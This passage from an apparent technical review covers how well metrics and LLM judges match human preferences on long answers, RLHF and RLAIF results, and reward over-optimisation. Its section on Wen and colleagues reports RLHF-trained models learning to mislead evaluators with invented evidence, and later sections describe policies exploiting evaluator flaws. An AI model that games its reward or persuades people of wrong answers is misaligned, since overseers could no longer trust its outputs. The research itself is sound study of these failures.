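| ROUGE | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| BLEURT | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Question likelihood | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
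| RankGen | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| BARTScore | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Longformer, trained on preferences | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 Curie, trained on preferences | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Another person | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 | – | – |

ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT compare the answer with human-written references. Question likelihood, RankGen and BARTScore measure how well the answer fits the question. Xu and colleagues trained the language models Longformer and GPT-3 Curie on WebGPT's human preference labels, so both are effectively reward models.

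On the expert pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer scored 0.68. No metric without preference training did better, and the best trained model scored only one point higher, too small a difference to be meaningful with 129 pairs (the standard error is about four points). The length rule isn't reliable, though, since it did slightly worse than chance on Hurdles pairs written by models. On the four crowdworker sets, no metric scored above 0.63.

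Agreement was somewhat better when people judged something narrower than overall preference. QAFactEval, one of the twelve metrics, takes phrases from an answer, writes a question about each, and answers those questions from source documents. LERC, a short-answer evaluator trained on MOCHA's ratings, then checks whether the two sets of phrases match. On WebGPT pairs where people had judged factual accuracy, QAFactEval scored 0.69, the best of any metric. On overall preference it scored only 0.50 and 0.54. A good evaluator of short answers can help check facts in a long one, but factual accuracy alone doesn't predict which answer people will prefer.

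### What experts and crowdworkers weigh

Xu and colleagues compared 50 explanations by the experts with 50 by WebGPT's crowdworkers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers. One expert preferred GPT-3's explanation of why people go bald on top because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer offered a single theory.

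Crowdworkers based their choice on conciseness or specific detail more often than experts did, and a reader can judge both without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups. The two groups judged different questions, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels will learn less about accuracy and completeness than one trained on experts' labels.

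Experts disagree with one another as well as with non-experts. Xu and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean one of them has judged badly. If one answer is more complete and the other easier to follow, two competent people can reasonably choose differently.

### How disagreement limits an evaluator's score

When people disagree about a pair, no evaluator can agree with all of them. Suppose a share $q$ of people would prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random agree with probability

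$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

while an evaluator that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.8, people agree with each other 68% of the time, and the best possible evaluator agrees with them 80% of the time.

Over many pairs, let $a$ be the average rate at which two people agree. The highest agreement that any evaluator can reach then lies between

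$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The maximum accuracy is at the lower end of its range if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if they split in the same proportion on every pair. It is between 0.80 and 0.89 for Xu's experts, where $a$ is 0.80, and between 0.73 and 0.84 for the WebGPT labels, where $a$ is 0.73. An accuracy of 0.62 on WebGPT pairs is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks, but still well below it.

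The formula also explains how a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge compared pairs of machine-written research reports and matched individual experts' verdicts 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Ignoring ties, the highest agreement a judge could reach with such experts is between 58% and 70%, so this judge may be close to the limit. However, the test had only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for the judge's score runs from 54% to 80%.

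In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an LLM judge of written arguments matched the human majority vote 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. Comparing these figures directly makes the judge look better than it is, because an evaluator can in principle match every majority verdict even when individual people disagree.

Wei and Jia treat human ratings as noisy measurements of a single true quality. Research reports seem to fit that model poorly. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank reports overall and rate separate aspects of them. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims. More labels would give a better estimate of what the average expert prefers, but they wouldn't make these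 two agree, so a single reward score has to be a compromise between them.

### Newer judges on long answers

LLM judges have replaced the metrics of 2023 in much of the field. The newer results are better, but by less than one might expect from the progress in language models.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, which its creators have since extended to newer models. It has 7,323 comparisons of long answers to 1,618 questions, in English and Chinese. Each question has an expert-checked reference answer. Annotators with relevant training listed the key points in the reference, looked for them in both answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. Their agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65) equals that of the most consistent group in Xu's study, even though Fan and colleagues deliberately chose answers of similar quality.

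| Evaluator | English | Chinese | English, without ties | Chinese, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| ROUGE | 55.5% | 49.7% | 57.5% | 53.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma | 56.0% | 48.3% | 58.2% | 52.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | 54.4% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 67.3% | 64.2% |
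| Auto-J-6B | 66.8% | 51.9% | 70.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | – | – |

The two Skywork models are reward models of the kind used in RLHF, and they do little better than ROUGE. They score 72% and 75% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, but good results there evidently don't carry over to choosing between long answers of similar quality. Auto-J, a small model trained specifically as an evaluator, has the best English score in the table but an unremarkable Chinese score.

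Unlike the experts in Xu's study, who tended to prefer longer answers, annotators here preferred the shorter answer in about 57% of the untied English pairs, perhaps because they counted key points and ignored padding. An evaluator that has learned to score long answers higher would do well on Xu's expert pairs but badly on these.

LLM judges are also poor at recognising ties. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models that Fan and colleagues checked, identified 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. A judge that picks a winner between two equally good answers during training rewards whatever happens to distinguish them.

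Fan and colleagues also ran newer models on Xu's expert pairs. GPT-5 scored 68.9%, GPT-4o 70.0% and Qwen2.5-32B 74.2%. There are too few pairs for these differences to mean much, but none of the scores is far above the 68% that Xu and colleagues got by picking the longer answer.

Results are more mixed when people rate single answers. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate the correctness and informativeness of 2,079 long answers by seven language models across three datasets. They calculated the correlation between automatic scores and these ratings separately for each model's answers.

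On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, a GPT-4 judge with detailed instructions reached correlations between 0.55 and 0.84. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence, ranged from −0.14 to 0.29. On WikiEval, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L did better than the GPT-4 judge for all seven models, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.75, compared with 0.34 to 0.60 for the judge. Overlap with a reference answer can still be a useful signal when the reference covers most of what a correct answer would say.

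These correlations, like GAVA's, compare answers to different questions, which is an easier test than choosing between two answers to the same question. Xian and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's scores clustered around 3, while people's clustered around 5. Scoring all answers lower by the same amount would not harm GRPO training.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preference comparisons between long answers. Most come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and the dataset treats an answer as preferred if it was posted later than another and still has a higher score. On a test sample, GPT-4o matched the human preference 69.4% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%.

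A linear model using nine features of the answers also scored 68.3%. Its largest weights were on coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41), while factuality had a weight of only 0.05. Automatic tools measured these features, so factuality's low weight may be due to an inaccurate tool. Another plausible explanation is that forum voters reward clear explanations without checking them. If so, an evaluator that matched their votes perfectly would be a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

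Hwang and colleagues tested judges on much longer texts, the reports that "deep research" systems write about computer science. Experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of 600 comparisons, and an automatic score based on Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them on 51.6%. Both figures understate agreement because ties were allowed, and a tie against a win counted as full disagreement. With half credit for those cases, agreement between experts rises to 82.9%. When the two experts agreed, the automatic score matched their verdict 62.4% of the time.

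Changing the judge model made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and three other models agreed with the experts on 51% to 57% of comparisons. All five date from 2025, and later models may do better.

Hwang and colleagues also found that the automatic score agreed with experts on 65.0% of 60 comparisons when the experts judged questions near their field, and on 57.3% of 75 comparisons when they judged questions they had written themselves, on topics they knew intimately. The samples are too small to establish the difference, but it fits the idea that an LLM judge resembles a well-informed general reader more than a specialist.

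### Errors that an average hides

An overall agreement figure can hide systematic errors. GPT-2 perplexity, another of the twelve metrics in Xu's study, scores an answer by how predictable its words are to a small language model. Pooled over all 3,478 comparisons, its accuracy works out at about 48%, close to chance. On Hurdles pairs that set a human answer against a model's, it was only 28%. People strongly preferred the human answers in those pairs, while the metric consistently gave better scores to the more predictable text that models write.

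LLM judges also have consistent biases, though milder ones. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in Jahan's test, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. This suggests a bias towards length, although the split also depends on how often people chose the shorter answer. Xian and colleagues found that LLM judges rarely gave long answers low scores, whereas ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave lower scores as answers got longer. They also found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each gave its own answers higher scores than the other two did.

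In Hwang's study, much of the disagreement between the experts and the automatic score involved one system, Elicit, whose reports the experts ranked lower. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), was 0.40 between the experts' ranking of the six systems and the automatic one, and 0.70 without Elicit. The researchers suspect that their reformatting of the reports made Elicit's less appealing to readers, so the disagreement may not be due to an error in the automatic score.

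Combining several judges removes only the errors they don't share. The overall scores from Hwang's judges correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, but each agreed with the experts on little more than half of the comparisons. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight LLM judges predicted human preferences less accurately than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on such preferences.

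Shared and predictable errors matter more in training than in evaluation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an evaluator's error random if, for a right or a wrong answer, it doesn't depend on anything else about the question or the response. It calls an error systematic if something about the response triggers it, for instance a certain word or layout. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the evaluator accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. The average reward is then

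$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

If an evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers ($\rho^+ = 0.1$) and rejects 20% of right ones ($\rho^- = 0.2$), right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the 0.1 common to both drops out. The errors shrink the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still receive more reward on average, and the policy cannot make random errors more likely.

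Now suppose that the evaluator accepts a wrong answer if and only if it contains a citation. If 10% of the policy's wrong answers contain one before training, the false-positive rate is again 0.1, and a test at that point would show no difference. But a wrong answer with a citation gets the same reward as a right one. On questions that the policy can't answer, training makes citations more common, and the false-positive rate can climb towards 1 even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

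Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how an evaluator's errors affect training on arithmetic problems, where they could control those errors exactly. Systematically rejecting some right answers had much the same effect as random noise, probably because the policy could still earn rewards with other right answers. Systematically accepting some wrong answers was more dangerous, with results ranging from a plateau below the achievable accuracy to a complete collapse in performance. The outcome depended on which wrong answers the evaluator accepted, which can't be determined from its overall error rate.

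## Training on human preferences and on a model's imitation of them

An evaluator like GAVA would have to compete with human preference labels as a source of reward. Before GAVA, OpenAI and DeepMind had each trained a question-answering model on such labels, and their results give a baseline.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write a paragraph that cites them. Nearly all the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5). The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, and labellers then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers. At ten minutes each, the comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. The labellers could mark every claim as supported or unsupported, but the reward model learned only from their overall verdicts. Doubling the number of comparisons raised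 the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8 percentage points.

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, and they preferred answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Best-of-64 sampling may have done better partly because it gave the model 64 attempts at searching the web.

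People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative because the model's answers and theirs both cited sources and had a similar style. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not normally be expected to beat them.

GopherCite, the DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gives a short answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. To qualify to label its answers, raters had to match the researchers' own verdicts at least 85% of the time, and only 24 of the first 100 candidates did. The final pool of 113 raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of two answers. The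 researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 such pairs.

The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on well-rated answers | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
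| Human-written answers | 83.5 | – |

Each test had only about 120 questions, so most of these figures are uncertain by about seven points. Choosing among many answers again helped more than reinforcement learning did, though combining the two worked best on ELI5. The reward model's score was also a useful measure of confidence. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest-scoring answers, the share of good answers rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

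Raters chose GopherCite's answers over human-written ones 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 42.9% on ELI5. WebGPT's ELI5 figure was much higher, at 69%, but Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite only with Reddit answers that linked to a source, which tend to be better than average.

### Replacing the labellers with a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the RLHF procedure but has a language model, instead of people, choose between the answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI preference labels on summaries of Reddit posts and on two sets of chatbot conversations, one judged for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

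Their labeller was Google's PaLM 2 Large. For summaries and helpfulness, it first wrote out its reasoning about the two responses. The researchers then used the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next word to produce a label such as 0.6 to 0.4. Because the order of the responses influenced the choice, they labelled each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. PaLM 2 Large favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56%.

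With the best prompt for each task, the labeller agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues note that people agree with each other on 73–77% of the summary data. This comparison favours the model, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. A reward model trained on the AI labels correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out human preferences for summaries, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpfulness, at 67.8% compared with 76.0%.

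People nevertheless liked the two trained policies about equally. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first policy named won. The "equal length" columns give estimates of the result if both responses were equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels v. starting model | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
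| Human labels v. starting model | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| AI labels v. human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

Correcting for length removes more than half of the improvement in summaries, for both human and AI labels. The AI labels did better on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, in 2023 prices.

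It isn't clear why less accurate reward models produced equally good policies. The policy was the smallest PaLM 2, and either set of labels may have been enough to bring it close to its limit. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit, but neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after correction for length. That dataset is closer to long-form question answering than the other three, so the equal results on those three may not apply to long-form question answering.

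### Using the model's score directly

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, which is closer to what Gabburo and colleagues proposed for GAVA. A language model rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, the method averages all ten, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

If the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The method then rescales the score to between −1 and 1. Averaging gives finer distinctions than whole-number ratings would, which matters when several answers to one prompt are similar in quality.

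The rater was the smallest PaLM 2, which had agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs when used as a labeller. People preferred summaries from the policy trained directly on its scores to the starting model's 74% of the time. When the same small model instead labelled pairs to train a reward model, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies, they chose the directly rewarded one 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length.

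Ziegler and colleagues found that learning a reward model has little downside when the labeller is perfectly consistent. This labeller was far from consistent, since its choice often depended on the order of the responses. That problem doesn't arise when it rates one response at a time. Lee and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a reward model trained on the early policy's responses becomes out of date as the policy changes, while a general language model was never trained on those responses.

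In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at errors in AI labels. Their newer labeller, Llama 3.3 70B, was less accurate on pairs where the human annotators had been less confident, and so was a reward model trained on AI labels. To address this, they train the reward model first on easy pairs, made by prompting a model to write one good response and one bad one, and gradually move on to pairs of ordinary responses.

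With Gemma 2B as the policy, the trained model beat the original in 93% of helpfulness comparisons, against 86% for Lee and colleagues' method. For summaries, the figures were 88% and 80%. However, GPT-4o made these comparisons, and language models can share preferences that people don't have, so the results don't show that people would notice the improvement.

### When people reward persuasion

In most of these experiments, a policy counts as better if people prefer its answers. WebGPT's labellers checked whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported a claim, but did not have to research whether the claim was true. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick whichever references labellers will find convincing.

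GopherCite shows that an answer can be supported without being true. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Probably no web page states that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has little chance of supporting the true answer.

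In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and reduced each question to two options, one right and one wrong. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose an option and argued for it. Because the right option was known, the researchers could check people's verdicts against it.

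The researchers trained the model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer.

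| Reward model | Error rate before | Error rate after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Evaluators approved of 6.0 percentage points more answers after training with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 points more with the general one, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one case, people's error rate after training was above 50%, which is worse than choosing between the two options at random. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its arguments had changed but their correctness had not. Before training, the model's argument for a wrong option was often inconsistent, and it sometimes defended one option and then the other. Afterwards its arguments were more coherent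 and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one argument, the model cited made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that these showed the answer was correct.

The three-minute limit can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same before and after training, and the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. People with more time would surely catch more errors, though, since the passage takes about 15 minutes to read.

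That reward model may not have had the passage as an input, which would be a flaw in the experiment. The paper lists only the question, options, answer and argument. Without the passage, a reward model could only learn which arguments sound right. But the list may be incomplete, because the paper also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though some of the policy's arguments quote the passage.

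### When votes miss what people like

A reward model trained on human labels can also misjudge answers unlike the labelled ones. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a small model on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. The model gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers, yet annotators preferred those answers to the top-voted human ones 57% of the time. When annotators compared different AI systems' answers to difficult research questions, the model agreed with the majority on only 38.3% of pairs.

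Part of the problem is probably unfamiliar style, because the training answers all came from a human forum. The training data also had no plainly off-topic answers, since forum users rarely post them.

Rosset and colleagues added pairs built so that one answer should be better. For example, an answer to the question should beat an answer to a related question, an answer written with relevant sources should beat one written without, and a sound answer should beat a copy into which a language model has inserted false claims. They kept only the kinds of pair where people chose the intended winner at least 70% of the time. With all the added pairs, agreement rose to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. They didn't use the model to train a policy, so how well it resists optimisation is unknown.

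### Whether a correctness check would resist persuasion

Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward of 1 for choosing the right option and 0 otherwise, regardless of how persuasive its argument was. The share of correct answers rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the learned reward models, which is good evidence for rewarding correctness. An evaluator with a reference answer could similarly give a low score to any answer that contradicts the reference, even if the answer is well argued.

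Most trained evaluators, including BEM and GAVA, also learned from human labels, but how easily raters can be persuaded of a wrong answer depends on their task. Wen's raters had three minutes to work out the answer themselves, with a persuasive argument in front of them. BEM's raters only had to compare a short answer with a reference, which leaves much less room for persuasion. References also come from people, but each question's reference has to be produced only once, so people can take their time. QuALITY's correct options, for example, came from several readers with no time limit.

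The objection is stronger when applied to what an evaluator actually learns. SQuArE's results without references suggest that a trained evaluator may rely heavily on how plausible an answer looks, and a policy could exploit that much as Wen's did. The reward in Wen's last experiment did not have this weakness, because checking which of two options the model chose requires no judgement of the text. That experiment therefore shows what a perfect evaluator might achieve, and a real one would probably do worse.

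Rewarding correctness alone did not improve the arguments in the question-answering version of that experiment, and evaluators often found them so unconvincing that they marked themselves as unsure. Weak arguments matter more in long answers, where readers mostly want the explanation, than in multiple-choice questions, where they still get the right option.

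## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a proxy score

Some of the clearest measurements of over-optimisation come from summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them for RLHF. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references.

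To test how far a policy could be optimised, the researchers then trained several against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that higher scores went with worse summaries. The paper's final policies have KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting models, while one of the over-optimised policies has a divergence of 250.

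Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from one model and kept the one that scored highest, either on ROUGE or on a reward model. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer samples, and at a much lower rate of human preference, than when they selected by the reward model.

They also measured pairwise accuracy on two summaries written by the same model, before and after RLHF.

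| Evaluator | Starting model's summaries | Trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |

The trained model's summaries seem to be harder to rank, since labellers also agreed with each other less (though the 60.4% is uncertain by about six points). The larger reward model kept most of its advantage over chance, whereas ROUGE lost all of its own. This policy was not trained on ROUGE, so training did not reward it for exploiting ROUGE's flaws. The improvement in the summaries was enough to make ROUGE useless for comparing them.

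### Question-answering metrics as the reward

A year earlier, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) had trained news summarisers on a reward closer to an answer evaluator (*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*). Their method blanks out a name in the article, gives a question-answering model only the summary, and checks whether the model can fill the gap. One metric is the token overlap between the model's answers and the missing names, and another is the probability it gives to the right name. This probability had a rank correlation with existing human ratings of 0.33 for readability and 0.31 for relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

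Scialom and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the two metrics and ROUGE-L to some of those ratings:

$$r = 0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27\,\text{QA}_{\text{conf}} + 0.64\,\text{QA}_{F_1}.$$

They trained summarisers on different rewards, and three English speakers rated the results on 50 articles.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.4 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
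| ROUGE-L | 41.6 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| All three metrics, equal weights | 38.3 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| All three metrics, fitted weights | 37.9 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, with extra training on the test articles | 38.0 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summaries | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Training on ROUGE-L produced the highest ROUGE-L score but almost unreadable text. The summaries often began sensibly and then became nonsensical. Training on the fitted reward improved relevance with little loss of readability. Because the question-answering metrics need only the article, the policy could also be trained on the test articles without their reference summaries, which improved relevance further.

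The comparison may not be entirely fair to ROUGE. In the question-answering runs, half of the training loss came from imitating reference summaries, which keeps a policy close to normal text. The paper doesn't give the proportion for the ROUGE run, where it may have been much lower.

The fitted metric was also a poor measure of the damage. It gives the equal-weights and fitted-weights policies the same score, 136.4, although readers rated their readability one point apart. It gives the ROUGE-trained policy, whose readability had collapsed, a score of 130.6, less than 2% below the starting model's 132.9.

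### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Tracing a whole curve with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human labellers. They defined the score of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

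They measured this movement by the square root of the KL divergence,

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

and found that the gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The fitted constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how soon the improvement turns into a decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

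Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. For best-of-n, the slope $a - 2bd$ reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b} = 1.25,$$

where the gain is 0.625. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and setting this equal to $1.25^2 \approx 1.56$ gives $n \approx 12$. Sampling more than 12 answers makes the chosen one worse. At $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, the gain is gone, and the highest-scoring answer is no better than one picked at random.

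For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, which reaches zero at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5.$$

The gain peaks at about 1.8, when $d \approx 4.5$, and returns to zero at $d \approx 12.2$. Raising $b$ from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak to $d \approx 2.7$.

These numbers are only illustrative, and real fits give the two methods different constants. Because $d$ does not measure effort in a comparable way across the methods, the later peak does not mean that reinforcement learning can safely apply more optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning each step builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement has no effect on either score. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared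 them at equal proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at equal average reward, human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally good, even though the policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved further.

Larger proxies and more training data both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

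### Why an agreement score cannot reveal the peak

An agreement score normally comes from answers that existed before training. Suppose that on those answers an evaluator's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer that scores $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

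The noise slows progress but never reverses it, as with random errors in right-or-wrong verdicts. As long as an evaluator's errors stay like this, optimising hard against its score won't eventually make answers worse, even if its agreement with people's preferences is mediocre.

According to Gao and colleagues, the decline happens mainly because training moves the policy's answers outside the range the proxy learned from, where its scores are less closely linked to quality. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

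Stiennon's smaller reward model had a flaw of this kind. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories, it preferred a good summary with "What should I do?" added at the end to the original about 66% of the time. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit do ask for advice, so the question often belongs in a summary. (The larger reward model preferred the original about three-quarters of the time.)

Suppose that 1% of a starting policy's summaries contain a flaw that the evaluator likes. A test on 500 pairs would include about ten such summaries, so the flaw could change the agreement score by about two percentage points at most. Yet a policy can raise the share of flawed summaries from 1% to 50% at a KL divergence of only

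$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6,$$

and the final policies in Stiennon's study had moved about ten times as far.

Early progress gives no better warning of when gains will peak. In Gao's reinforcement learning runs, the same value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $b$ differed. A weak proxy and a strong one may therefore produce similar gains at first but peak at very different points.

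An agreement score still gives some information about how an evaluator will perform as a reward. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimisation, even if they differ in size and training data. But all their proxies had the same design and learned from the same gold model. ROUGE, a trained classifier such as GAVA and an LLM judge are likely to fail on different kinds of answer, so equal agreement is a less reliable guide to how they would compare as rewards.

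### Penalties and early stopping

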